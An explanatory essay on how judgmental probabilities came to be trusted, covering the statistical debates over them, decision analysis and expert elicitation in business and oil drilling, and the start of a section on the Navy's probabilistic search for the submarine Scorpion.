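# How organizations came to trust judgmental probabilities, and what this means for estimates of AI risk

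## What is a judgmental probability, and why was it distrusted?

A judgmental probability, which statisticians also call a subjective probability, is a number that states how likely a person thinks an event is when no long record of similar events could settle the matter. For example, a sales director might put the chance of a successful product launch at 60%, or an engineer might estimate that a new kind of plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a certain accident each year. Companies, defense and intelligence agencies and safety regulators began to use such numbers in the decades after the Second World War, though some later dropped them. AI researchers and forecasters now give judgmental probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control.

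People distrusted judgmental probabilities from the start, and much of that distrust came from an older dispute among statisticians and philosophers over what "probability" means.

### Frequency and belief

On one view, a probability is a frequency. The statistician Jerzy Neyman, a founder of modern hypothesis testing, credited this idea to the first crook who loaded his dice. According to Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, the crook must have noticed that a die falls on each side with a steady frequency over many throws, and that this frequency is a property of the die, like its weight. He then had to throw the loaded die many times to learn its new frequencies. Insurers also learn frequencies from many cases when they compile tables of deaths and accidents.

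On this view, there is no probability to measure without a long run of cases. Neyman quotes the mathematician Richard von Mises, who wrote that his theory had nothing to do with how probable another war between Germany and Liberia was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), von Mises held that even the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, has "no meaning at all for us".

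That is a lot to give up for rigor, since most decisions concern one person, one war or one product. Frequencies also require more judgment than they seem to. A philosophy professor who wonders about his chance of living to 80 is a man, a non-smoker and a professor, and the share of people who reach 80 differs among those groups. Somebody has to choose the reference class, the set of past cases from which to take the frequency, and the frequencies do not determine which class to choose.

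On the rival view, a probability is a degree of belief. Three writers gave this idea its modern form: the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s and the American statistician Leonard Savage in 1954. They wanted to define a degree of belief without appealing to an inner feeling of confidence. De Finetti defined it by the price a person would accept for a bet. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. If a person is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at $0.60, their probability of rain is 0.60.

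Savage inferred a person's probabilities from their choices instead. Cooke (2004), in *The anatomy of the squizzel*, explains the method with two lottery tickets. One pays $10,000 if France wins the next soccer World Cup and $100 otherwise; the other pays the same if the USA wins. If John takes the French ticket, he believes in a French victory at least as strongly as in an American one. Savage proved that if a person's choices meet a few conditions, exactly one set of probabilities fits all of those choices. One condition is transitivity, which means that someone who picks France over the USA and the USA over Belgium must pick France over Belgium. Savage meant these conditions as a standard for rational choice, and psychologists have since found that people often violate them.

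### The betting argument

Beliefs should obey the rules of probability because someone whose beliefs break them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Suppose somebody gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6. By de Finetti's definition, this person will pay 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if it rains, and another 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if it stays dry. The two tickets cost 1.20 together, but exactly one of them will pay out, so the buyer loses 0.20 whatever the weather.

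If the same person lowers both numbers to 0.4, they will still lose money, because they will now sell the two tickets for 0.80 together and owe 1 to whoever bought them. Only a pair of probabilities that adds up to 1 is safe. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and one can also be made against anyone who breaks the other rules of probability. Nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose probabilities follow the rules. Without that second result the argument would be weak, because following the rules might not protect anyone from exploitation.

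Ramsey argued that people can't escape the problem by refusing the bets, because every decision is in a sense a bet. If a company's sales office plans on a 60% chance that a product will be ready on time, while its warehouse plans on a 60% chance of delay, the company is in effect making both bets. Literal bets do raise problems. Placing a bet can change the bettor's opinion or the event itself, as when a large wager on a good night's sleep keeps the bettor awake. Some bets would also pay out only when nobody could use the winnings. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended.

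A more serious limit is that the argument constrains how a person's probabilities fit together but leaves each single number almost unconstrained, so a badly informed person can still be consistent. During a monsoon, someone who gives rain a probability of 0.01 and no rain 0.99 is as safe from a Dutch book as someone who says 0.6 and 0.4.

### Chance and ignorance

The two views differ most over uncertainty that comes from not knowing. Engineers and risk analysts call this epistemic uncertainty, as opposed to aleatory uncertainty, which is chance variation in the world. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* gives the example of a person who flips a coin and slaps it against the wrist. Before the flip, the uncertainty is aleatory. Once the coin has landed, it is either heads or tails, and the only uncertainty left is the person's ignorance of which. Someone who treats probabilities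 as degrees of belief gives heads a probability of 50% both before and after the flip.

A strict frequentist cannot give a fixed quantity a probability other than zero or one, even if its value is unknown. In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937), Neyman used the example of the thousandth decimal of π, which he did not know but which no experiment makes vary. The average income of Londoners in 1935 was also fixed. He saw no practical meaning in asking how probable it was that this average lay between £100 and £300, since the answer could only be zero or one.

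Most questions that organizations care about involve both chance and ignorance. Whether a given pump fails this year is partly chance, but the failure rate for pumps of that design is a fixed, unknown number that more testing would narrow down. The same 50% can therefore reflect very different states of knowledge. It is well established for a coin that someone has tossed ten thousand times. For a bent coin that nobody has tossed, 50% may be a fair statement of ignorance, and eight heads in ten tosses should change it a lot. A subjectivist records the difference by spreading belief over the possible rates of heads, narrowly for the tested coin and widely for the bent one. The historian of statistics Stigler argues that the philosopher Karl Popper missed this distinction when he published a paradox in 1958 meant to show that subjectivist inference was foolish. Savage wrote to Popper about the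 error, but Popper later reprinted the example unchanged.

### Scoring a forecaster

Even if a probability is a belief, we can test how good a person's probabilities are. Weather forecasters faced this test early because they make many forecasts and learn the outcomes within a day. The usual test is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will occur. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, ran this test on 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. Rain followed 7% of the forecasts below 20%, but only half of those at 80% or more. The forecasts carried information, since rain was more common when the stated chance was higher, but the highest probabilities were much too high.

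Brier also wanted a single score that forecasters could not game. He had seen that under many scoring rules they did better by hedging than by writing down what they thought. The Brier score takes the stated probability, subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), squares the difference and averages over all forecasts. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens, because 0.2 squared is 0.04, and 0.64 if it does not. (Brier's own formula adds the error on "no rain" to the error on "rain", which doubles every figure.)

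Because the score squares the error, a forecaster expects to do best by stating the probability she believes. Suppose she believes 0.8. If she states 0.8, she expects a score of 0.04 eight times in ten and 0.64 twice in ten, for an average of 0.16. If she rounds up to 1, she expects 0 eight times and 1 twice, for a worse average of 0.20. Any other number also gives a worse average than 0.16.

A well-calibrated forecast can still be unhelpful. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a farmer choose a day to cut hay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* cite a related point by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose exactly one of two events happens. A forecaster who gave both 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25. Almost anyone would prefer a forecaster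 who gave 0.9 to the event that happened and 0.1 to the other, who is slightly off in calibration but has a better score of 0.01.

### Why Fisher and Neyman rejected priors

Statisticians met degrees of belief mainly as the Bayesian prior, the probability that a person gives a hypothesis before seeing the data. Thomas Bayes's rule, published in 1763, updates the prior in light of the data. Suppose a coin is either fair or loaded to land heads 80% of the time, and it lands heads once. Someone who began at 50% for "loaded" should move to about 62%, while someone who began at 1% should move to about 1.6%. After fifty tosses with forty heads, both should be above 99%. The prior therefore matters most when data are scarce, which is when organizations turn to judgment.

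Nineteenth-century statisticians called this kind of reasoning inverse probability, and many chose the prior by assuming that all values of an unknown quantity were equally likely. Ronald Fisher, the most influential statistician of his time, attacked this flat prior in *Inverse Probability* (1930) as "just as arbitrary as any other could be", because it changes with the scale on which the quantity is expressed. Suppose we know only that a runner takes between 10 and 20 seconds over 100 yards. If all times are equally likely, the chance that he beats 15 seconds is one half. But his speed is then between 5 and 10 yards a second, and if all speeds are equally likely instead, the chance is two thirds.

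Fisher accepted a prior that came from real frequencies, for instance when the population under study was itself a random draw from a larger one whose make-up was known, but he thought such cases trivial. In all other cases, he held that inverse probability "must be wholly rejected" (Aldrich 2008, *R. A. Fisher on Bayes and Bayes' Theorem*). He offered methods that needed no prior, and so did Neyman, whose methods included confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated uses. The 95% does not measure how strongly anyone should believe that a particular interval contains that value.

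The scale argument refutes the claim that ignorance yields a unique, neutral prior. It is a much weaker objection to the view of Savage, who never claimed neutrality and treated a probability as one person's opinion, open to revision. The frequentists also relied on judgment. Neyman left the researcher to decide which kind of error mattered more and what counted as success, and in 1937 he allowed that several theories of probability could be equally legitimate.

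The argument influenced statisticians more than its strength warranted. *R. A. Fisher on the History of Inverse Probability* (Zabell, 1989) finds that inverse methods stayed respectable until the 1920s and that Fisher and then Neyman eclipsed them for the next quarter century. *The Resistible Rise of Bayesian Thinking in Management* (Cabantous and Gond, 2015) reports that most statistics departments all but banned Bayes's ideas after the Second World War. Anyone who wanted a business or ministry to use judgmental probabilities in the 1950s was proposing something that most trained statisticians had learned to regard as a mistake.

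### Four complaints

Outside statistics few people cared about flat priors. Managers, officials and engineers raised plainer objections, and four of them kept coming back.

One objection was that the numbers are arbitrary. Two experts can look at the same evidence and give 5% and 40% without either breaking the rules of probability. The word "subjective" added to the distrust. Cabantous and Gond trace how, in the late nineteenth century, it came to suggest something capricious, the opposite of science. There is also evidence for the worry. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), the statistician Anthony O'Hagan reports asking people on his training courses how likely it was that the number of Muslims in England and Wales exceeded 8 million, and how likely that it exceeded 2 million. About 90 people answered in each order, and those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities for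 both. A probability that shifts with the order of the questions is a poor basis for deciding whether to build a factory. Still, a probability can depend on who gives it without being capricious. A doctor's 30% and a passer-by's 30% are both subjective, but we could soon tell them apart by comparing the two people's past forecasts.

*The number implies false precision.* Savage's proof yields one exact probability for every event, but few people have preferences fine enough to separate 0.62 from 0.64. Many would buy a ticket at 0.50 and sell it only at 0.70, which suggests a range. O'Hagan asked people to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow airport and to give a travel time they were 95% sure not to exceed, and another they were "almost sure" not to exceed. Whichever question came first, the average answer was about 90 minutes. "95%" seems to have meant no more to them than "very likely".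 Rounding or stating a range partly answers this objection, but going back to words does not, since "very likely" is vaguer still. Some of the experts whom nuclear regulators asked about reactor accidents declined to give any number.

*Nobody can check a probability against a single event.* If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, neither outcome shows whether she was right. The best answer is to check her forecasts over many events, which works for rain but works badly for rare disasters. Suppose one engineer puts the chance of an accident this year at 1 in 1,000, another puts it at 1 in 10,000, and no accident occurs. Their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.00000001, so the year has barely separated them, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten. One can test the engineers on other questions with known answers, but then somebody must judge whether skill on those questions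 carries over. People often do poorly on such tests. In some studies that O'Hagan reviews, as few as 65% of the intervals that people had called 95% certain contained the true value. Cooke, who had run a large program of expert studies at Delft, called it "foolhardy" to use subjective assessments without verifying performance.

*Nobody is accountable for the number.* An insurer whose table turns out wrong can go back to the data, but when a panel's probability turns out wrong, the experts can say that the analyst combined their views, and the analyst can say that the views were theirs. Cooke asks whether the experts or the analyst should sign off. Pooling, which combines several people's probabilities into one, makes this worse because it can produce a number that nobody believes. If one expert says 10% and another says 90%, the average is 50%, which neither believes. O'Hagan asks, "Whose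 probability distribution is this?" and concedes that even a figure the group reached through discussion may be more a compromise than a shared belief. For a regulator who must defend a decision in court or before a parliament, this problem can matter more than the other three complaints together, and better forecasting does not remove it.

### Accuracy, use and legitimacy

The complaints concern different things, including accuracy, use and legitimacy. Accuracy is how well stated probabilities match what happens, as measured by calibration and the Brier score. Use is whether a probability changes a decision. Decision analysis, for example, is a method for choosing between options by putting probabilities and values on their possible outcomes, so it cannot be done without probabilities. A probability is legitimate if the people affected accept it as a proper basis for the decision, whether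 or not it is accurate.

A number can have any of these qualities without the others. Brier opened his paper by remarking that the forecasts with the best scores may not be the most useful. The man who says 30% every morning, for example, may be right on average, but his forecast doesn't help anyone tell one day from another. A dam owner's estimate of the risk to the village below may be excellent, and the villagers may still refuse to be governed by it because the owner produced it. A committee can also follow a procedure that everybody respects and adopt a figure that is badly off.

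During the Second World War, Cabantous and Gond note, Bayesian methods helped American analysts find German submarines and helped Alan Turing break the Enigma cipher. Governments kept that work secret, so it did not improve the reputation of Bayesian methods, which university statisticians continued to treat as discredited after 1945.

Cabantous and Gond draw on a school of sociology that explains a theory's success or failure in the same way, by looking at who promoted it, with what tools and against whom. When an organization adopts judgmental probabilities, its decision is evidence about persuasion, software, careers and rules at least as much as about how good the numbers are. Some in that school go further and say that a theory becomes true because people accept it. That cannot be right for probabilities, because whether it rains does not depend on which forecast people accept.

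## How did business managers begin to use judgmental probabilities?

Business managers first learned about judgmental probabilities in the classroom. In the late 1950s most university statisticians still rejected the idea, but a few teachers at Harvard Business School, and soon afterwards at Stanford's School of Engineering, built practical courses on it. They then brought their method, decision analysis, to companies as consultants. Energy and drug companies, among others, kept using it, but it never became the standard way to run a business.

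### From the classroom into firms

The first textbooks came from Harvard. Robert Schlaifer published *Probability and Statistics for Business Decisions* in 1959, and he and Howard Raiffa published a more mathematical book in 1961 (Smith and von Winterfeldt, *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, 2004). Raiffa had moved to Harvard from Columbia University's statistics department. In an interview with Cabantous and Gond, he recalled that treating a probability as a belief came more naturally to his business students, who had never learned frequentist statistics, than to Columbia's statistics students, who had.

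Raiffa also studied the school's teaching cases, which describe decisions managers have faced. In many of them, the decision depended on uncertainties for which the firm had no sample to analyze. A company with a radically new product, for example, could only ask its production managers, marketing specialists and financial experts, and standard statistics gave it no way to use their answers. By 1958 Raiffa and Schlaifer saw it as their mission "to spread the gospel".

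Managers needed simple tools, because few would work through Savage's conditions for rational choice. Raiffa drew decision trees for students who struggled with the mathematics. These diagrams branch at every choice and uncertain event, with a probability on each uncertain branch and a payoff at each tip. One decision analyst told Cabantous and Gond that managers would "go nuts" if he asked for their utility function, but that it was easy to get them to talk about a decision and draw a tree of it. A utility function is a formula for how much a person values each sum of money.

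Ronald Howard, an engineer, was the leading figure at Stanford and gave decision analysis its name in 1966. He had been teaching a course at a General Electric nuclear power station when an engineer in the class asked whether the course could help solve a problem, and the two worked on it for eight months. Howard and his colleague James Matheson set up a decision analysis group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which did research for paying clients. Doctoral students spent a year working inside a company. In about 1980, several leaders of the group left to found a consulting firm, Strategic Decisions Group.

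Raiffa and Schlaifer were meanwhile trying to collect probability judgments from executives, and by 1962 they were doing so at the chemical company Du Pont. Even statisticians who agreed with them had predicted that real experts would refuse to give probabilities. Raiffa found that experts would answer but that the wording of the question mattered. He learned to ask for the same judgment in two ways and to discuss any mismatch openly. For instance, a sales director might give a 70% chance that sales will pass 10,000 units and later a 50% chance that they won't. The two answers add up to 120%, so the director has to reconsider them.

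### What a geologist's number is worth

Oil drilling suited the method well because each well is a large, irreversible bet on a single site, and the company employs someone who knows a good deal about that site. C. Jackson Grayson studied how independent oil and gas producers made these bets in his Harvard dissertation, which the American Oil & Gas Historical Society dates to 1958 and which was later published as *Decisions under uncertainty* (Grayson, 1960). According to one reader's notes on the book (Novel Investor, *Decisions Under Uncertainty by C. Jackson Grayson Jr*), Grayson wrote that operators sometimes acted on "hunches, rumors, waves of optimism" or what they had eaten for breakfast.

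An invented example shows what decision analysis offered instead. Suppose a well costs $200,000 to drill, and a strike is worth $1 million and a dry hole nothing. The company's geologist studies the rock and puts the chance of a strike at 0.3. Drilling would then bring in 0.3 × $1,000,000 = $300,000 on average, for an expected gain of $100,000 after the cost of the well, compared with nothing if the company doesn't drill. A company that can afford many such wells should drill.

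This calculation requires the geologist's estimate. Drilling records might show that one in ten exploratory wells in the region struck oil, but those wells were on other sites, and the geologist has evidence about this one.

A manager who distrusts the 0.3 can work out how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. Drilling breaks even at a probability of 0.2, because 0.2 times $1 million equals the $200,000 cost. If a better-informed geologist would have said 0.25 or 0.45, the company should still drill. The error does harm only if the better-informed figure is below 0.2. At 0.1, for example, drilling would lose an expected $100,000.

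The manager can also work out how much to pay for more evidence. Suppose somebody could say for certain whether the site holds oil. The answer would be yes three times in ten, and the company would drill and gain $800,000. It would be no seven times in ten, and the company would not drill and would gain nothing. The expected gain is 0.3 × $800,000 = $240,000, which is $140,000 more than the company expects without the answer. The company should therefore pay no more than $140,000 for any survey of the site. Howard's group called this limit the value of clairvoyance.

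Real surveys make mistakes, so they are worth less. Suppose a seismic survey gives a good report on 80% of sites that hold oil and on 20% of sites that don't. The company will then get a good report 38% of the time, with 24% coming from sites with oil and 14% from sites without. If it drills only after a good report, its expected gain is 0.24 × $1,000,000 − 0.38 × $200,000 = $164,000. That is $64,000 more than the $100,000 it would expect from drilling without a survey, so the survey is worth at most $64,000. After a bad report, the chance of oil drops to about 10%, and the company should not drill.

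Evidence is worth most when the geologist's number is close to the break-even point:

| Geologist's probability of oil | Expected gain from drilling | Better choice | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −$100,000 | don't drill | $80,000 |
| 0.2 | $0 | either | $160,000 |
| 0.3 | $100,000 | drill | $140,000 |
| 0.5 | $300,000 | drill | $100,000 |
| 0.8 | $600,000 | drill | $40,000 |

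The calculation so far considers only averages, but seven in ten of these wells will be dry, and a small operator may not survive one dry hole. According to *Software Uses Risk Attitude in Prospect Appraisal* in Oil & Gas Journal, expected value gives too little weight to the chance of a very large loss. The article credits Grayson with first recommending utility theory for exploration ventures. Howard's version of the theory, in Howard and Matheson's (1984) collection *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, starts from what he called the certain equivalent, the smallest sure sum for which a person would sell a gamble. The owner of a coin toss that pays $500 on heads might accept as little as $150 for it, although its average payoff is $250.

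Howard often described a firm's attitude to risk by one figure, its risk tolerance. This is roughly the largest sum for which the firm would accept an even chance of winning that sum or losing half of it. If R is the risk tolerance and x stands for each possible gain or loss, the certain equivalent is −R times the natural logarithm of the expected value of e^(−x/R). For a company with a risk tolerance of $1 million, the well in the example is worth about $10,000 rather than $100,000. A company with a risk tolerance of $500,000 should turn it down, because drilling would be as bad for it as a sure loss of about $50,000. But it should accept a quarter share of the well, which is worth about $13,000 to it. Grayson's operators also had to decide whether to share the risk with others.

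Some independent producers did use the method. *Decision Analysis and Its Application in the Choice Between Two Wildcat Oil Ventures*, published in the 1980s in *Interfaces*, a journal of management practice, describes a producer who used a decision tree to choose between two drilling sites, considering the geology, the engineering and his own attitude to risk.

### The Stanford interview

Much can depend on the geologist's 0.3, so analysts needed a reliable way to obtain it. Carl Spetzler, one of the Stanford doctoral students, developed an interview to do this while working at Standard Oil of Indiana. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) describes how the SRI group used the interview, and Howard and Matheson's collection reprints an earlier version of the paper from a 1972 conference. The SRI group called the procedure probability encoding.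 It is now more often called elicitation, a term for any structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts.

The psychology behind the interview came from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who were then beginning to publish their work on errors of judgment. They compared judging a probability with judging a distance. People use haze as a clue to how far away a hill is, which usually works because distant hills look hazier. But it leads them to overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them on a clear day. Knowing about the error doesn't change how far away the hill looks, but a ship's captain can allow for it when steering through mist. The interviewer's job is to help the expert correct probabilities in the same way.

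Before interviewing anyone, the analyst varies each input to the decision model to see which ones could change the choice. Only those inputs justify a long interview, which has five stages.

The interviewer begins with *motivating*, which means explaining the task and looking for reasons why the expert might give a biased answer. A sales manager may forecast low so that actual sales look good. Other experts may hide their doubts because they think someone in their position ought to know the answer. Many experts have seen a single-figure forecast turn into a commitment. The interviewer explains that a probability distribution doesn't commit them to any one value, because it spreads the probability over all the possible values.

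*Structuring* means defining the quantity so precisely that the interviewer and the expert can't interpret it differently. A clairvoyant should be able to state its value without asking for clarification. "The price of wheat in 1974" fails this test because the clairvoyant would have to ask which wheat, on what date, at which exchange, and whether to give the buying or selling price. "The closing price of durum wheat on June 30, 1975, at the Chicago Commodity Exchange" passes. In the drilling example, "oil at this site" also fails, because a well can find a little oil and still lose money. The geologist needs a definition such as "at least 100 barrels a day in the first month".

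The interviewer also lets experts use their own units, which in the oil business may be gallons, barrels or tank cars. If the quantity depends on something else, the two of them split it into parts and estimate each part separately (decomposition), because people are bad at combining several uncertainties in their heads. Unstated assumptions are another danger at this stage. An expert who forecasts sales may silently leave out wars, strikes and price controls, and then feel no surprise or responsibility when one of them ruins the forecast. Once an assumption is written down, the interviewer can ask how likely it is to hold, or ask someone else if the expert is the wrong person to answer.

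During *conditioning*, the interviewer asks what the expert's judgment is based on and listens for habits that distort it. Recent or vivid events come to mind easily and so seem more likely than they are. For example, news about a competitor can sway a sales forecast far more than past experience with such news would justify. Experts may also start from a handy figure, such as last year's sales or the current business plan, and move too little from it. This mistake, called anchoring, makes their ranges too narrow. People also tend to judge an event likely when they can easily imagine how it would come about. The remedy is to work out an equally plausible story with the opposite outcome.

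People also give too much weight to a specific new fact and too little to the general record. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein describe a company that had expected high demand for a new product. A market test came out slightly unfavorable, and the company switched to expecting low demand, although similar tests had been unreliable. Their remedy is to ask for separate judgments of the general record and the new evidence. Suppose the company had put the chance of high demand at 70% before the test, and suppose such tests come out unfavorable for 30% of products that go on to sell well and 50% of those that don't. By Bayes's rule, the chance of high demand drops only to 58%, so the company should still have expected high demand.

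*Encoding* is the stage that produces numbers. The interviewer asks for the highest and lowest plausible values, and then for a story of how the outcome could fall outside them. Experts usually widen their range after imagining such a story. The interviewer then brings out the probability wheel, a disk with a red and a blue sector and a fixed pointer at the center. The expert chooses between two bets, for example one that next year's production will stay below a certain number of units and one that the pointer will end up on red after a spin. The interviewer enlarges or shrinks the red sector until the expert has no preference. If red then covers 35% of the disk, the expert's probability that production will stay below that number is 0.35. The method applies Savage's idea of inferring beliefs from choices.

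The expert never has to name a probability, which helps people who dislike doing so. The interviewer avoids starting from a likely value, because the expert would anchor on it. The interviewer also plots each answer on a graph to spot inconsistencies. The wheel works for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, because people can't tell very thin slices apart. For rarer events, the interviewer can use a comparison such as ten heads in a row (about a 1 in 1,000 chance).

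The last stage is *verifying*. The interviewer draws a curve through the points and shows the expert what it implies. For instance, the curve might have two peaks even though the expert believes there is one most likely value. The interviewer then offers pairs of bets that should look equally good to the expert if the curve is right. If the expert has no preference in three to five pairs, both can be fairly confident that the curve represents what the expert thinks. If the expert prefers one bet, they go back and correct the answers.

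Spetzler and Staël von Holstein thought it dangerous to let experts assign probabilities alone, even experts with training in statistics, so they also distrusted questionnaires. Preparing the expert could take longer than eliciting the numbers. But the interviewer compares the expert's answers only with one another, so a geologist could give consistent answers and still be wrong about the rock.

### Why many managers resisted

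Many managers found it hard to think in probability distributions and were more comfortable with single figures. *From Statistical Decision Theory to Practice*, an article in *Management Science*, reported this based on experiments and two years of watching a committee that chose which new products and expansions to fund. Decision makers also cared a great deal about the chance of missing a target, and the format in which they saw the probabilities could change what they chose. Managers therefore have some reason to be wary, because whoever prepares the chart can influence the decision.

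However, relying on a single figure can be expensive. Howard and Matheson's collection includes a 1976 article by the petroleum engineer E. C. Capen about the trans-Alaska oil pipeline, which its planners had estimated in 1969 would cost $900 million. Capen noted that almost everyone on the project knew it couldn't cost much less, but that labor disputes, weather, shortages, design problems and official delays could all make it cost far more. He thought the 1969 estimate should have been a range of $0.8 billion to $3 billion. It would have been hard to defend $900 million as a best guess alongside that range.

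By the time Capen wrote, the estimate had reached almost $8 billion, so even his range, drawn up with hindsight, was much too narrow. He had left out inflation and the oil embargo because reasonable forecasters might have missed them in 1969. The Stanford interviewers tried to bring unstated assumptions of this kind into the open, and the example suggests how hard that is.

Managers may have had good reason to be reluctant. Giauque (1975), in *Organizational Decision Making*, judged that formal techniques had "a disappointing track record in general management", despite some outstanding successes. Drawing on Richard Cyert and James March's study of how firms behave, he argued that companies hold together partly by keeping their goals vague. Departments that disagree can all support a vague goal, and standard procedures let each of them predict what the others will do. A manager who asks everyone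 to state probabilities and values may expose a conflict that the firm had been managing quietly. Giauque advised choosing carefully which problems to analyze, because explicit rationality does harm at some levels of a firm.

Managers also have motives that they would rather not put in a decision tree. Rex Brown, who applied decision analysis for some fifty years, gives an example in an essay on his career, *Decision theory as an aid to private choice* (Brown, 2012). In 1961 he advised the European vice-president of Stanley Tools to put a new regional headquarters in southern Germany, using a model that included only the economic criteria the vice-president had given him. The vice-president chose Geneva because it had an international school for his children.

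The most direct evidence on adoption comes from *Psychological and Organizational Factors Influencing Decision Process Innovation* (See and Clemen, 2005), which surveyed 160 senior managers from a variety of organizations. Managers' attitudes to decision analysis mattered, as did the culture of the organization and how centralized it was. Many managers also saw decision analysis as a threat to their value, discretion and control, a barrier that earlier studies of innovation had not examined. This barrier was weaker in organizations with strict rules and a clear hierarchy, presumably because managers there felt their authority was safe.

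A survey can't show which came first, and managers who had never used the method may have given a reason that sounded respectable. But the result makes sense, because the method requires managers who once relied on experience to get probabilities from the geologist or the sales staff and leave a written record that others can check. See and Clemen also cite an experiment in which people who thought themselves expert were less likely to follow a formal decision rule, and were more confident than the others but did worse.

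Grayson himself gave up on the tools of management science. In 1973 he wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that he had explicitly used "absolutely none" of them, and that he would not have done better with them. Zeleny (1975), in *Managers without Management Science?*, asked how he could know. Grayson could not rerun his decisions with the models. The models' defenders had the same problem, because a firm sees only the results of the choice it made.

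### Promotion and decline

Cabantous and Gond based their history on archives and on interviews with 32 decision analysts, including some founders of the field. They report that supporters of decision analysis found allies in business and engineering schools when statistics departments were hostile. These supporters used decision trees and software to let managers apply the theory without studying it. They also founded journals that accepted short, non-technical cases, and their consulting firms showed that clients would pay. In 1982 Brown and a colleague wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that many organizations already used decision analysis as routinely as market research.

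That claim was optimistic. Smith and von Winterfeldt found that the number of articles on decision analysis in *Management Science* grew from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s and then fell somewhat. According to Brown, Harvard Business School had stopped teaching the subject by the 1990s. Brown also quotes Kahneman, who recalled that around 1973 he and Tversky thought decision analysis "would conquer the world". Kahneman tried a version of it at Israel's foreign ministry, called the result an "abject failure" and remained skeptical, though he added that many of the ideas had become part of good practice.

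Cabantous and Gond call the outcome a "half-success" and offer several explanations. Consultants left after short projects, before the method could become a habit. Some teachers put students off by making the subject dry. The field's leaders were also strict about who belonged. In 1992 Howard sorted his rivals into "heathens, heretics, or cults" and defended what he called the "old-time religion". In the mid-1990s, practitioners complained that the main professional society had become too academic, and some of them formed a group that academics and consultants could join only by invitation.

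Part of the decline may only be apparent, because authors began sending practical cases to medical and military journals instead. Article counts are also a poor measure of what firms do. The 32 people interviewed had all made careers in decision analysis and were judging its success against their own early hopes, so the interviews reveal little about the many managers who never tried it. Brown notes that companies have reported a number of successes, but he had not seen anyone document either their effect on managers' decisions or the real motive for the analysis.

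Decision analysis has remained in use in oil and gas, drug development, medicine, environmental policy, the armed forces and research management. Cabantous and Gond found that its practitioners had trouble explaining why it took hold in these fields and not in others. One plausible reason is that drilling a well or testing a drug is a large, separate decision with a specialist whose judgment bears directly on it. Even in these fields, its use has been uneven. In a lecture 55 years after Grayson's dissertation, Bratvold (2013) listed poor understanding of probabilities among the weaknesses of decision-making in the oil and gas industry. Another was valuing information without reference to any decision, which is a mistake because a survey, in the drilling example, is worth nothing if the company would drill regardless of the results.

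The interview has held up better than the hope of transforming management. Smith and von Winterfeldt wrote in 2004 that analysts still widely used Spetzler and Staël von Holstein's procedure and variations on it. Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978) wrote that the earliest version of *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* was for a private client in 1973. By 1978 the US Defense Department was paying for the work.

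## How far did defense and intelligence agencies accept numerical probabilities?

Like the oil companies, but on a larger scale, defense agencies had to act on events with no useful record behind them, and they employed people who knew something about those events. In the 1960s, US Navy analysts turned these people's opinions into probabilities and met little resistance. Intelligence analysts, whose job is to judge uncertain matters, resisted for much longer. Some adopted percentages in the 1970s but gave them up within a few years. The rule American analysts follow today assigns percentage ranges to the words they use for likelihood but does not require them to state a number.

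### The search for the Scorpion

In May 1968 the nuclear submarine *Scorpion* left the Mediterranean for her home port of Norfolk, Virginia. Her crew reported her position on May 21, about 50 miles south of the Azores, and she was overdue six days later, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Scorpion (SSN-589)*. Underwater microphones had picked up an explosion and then crushing sounds. The Navy used these recordings to mark out a search area some 400 miles southwest of the Azores, where the sea is more than 10,000 feet deep, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

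In *Search Theory* (2017), an INFORMS magazine profile, the mathematician Lawrence Stone recalls how the analysis began. John Craven, who led it, and Frank Andrews, a retired submarine captain, described several ways the *Scorpion* might have sunk. Tony Richardson, of the consulting firm Wagner Associates, had to turn their scenarios into a map of how likely the wreck was to be in each place. Stone, a colleague of Richardson's who had recently finished his doctorate, flew to the Azores and spent seven weeks aboard the search ship *Mizar*, using math tables, a slide rule and a small desktop calculator to advise the crew where to look.

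*Operations analysis during the underwater search for Scorpion* (Richardson and Stone, 1971) describes nine scenarios, each with a weight for its credibility. Other people supplied the scenarios and weights, and the mathematicians combined them by simulation. In each run, a computer picks a scenario at random in proportion to its weight, picks values for whatever the scenario leaves open, such as the submarine's course or speed, and marks the grid square where the wreck would come to rest. After thousands of runs, the share of marks in a square is that square's probability. For example, if half the weight belongs to a scenario that puts the wreck in a certain square 60% of the time, and the other half to scenarios that put it there 20% of the time, the square's probability is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

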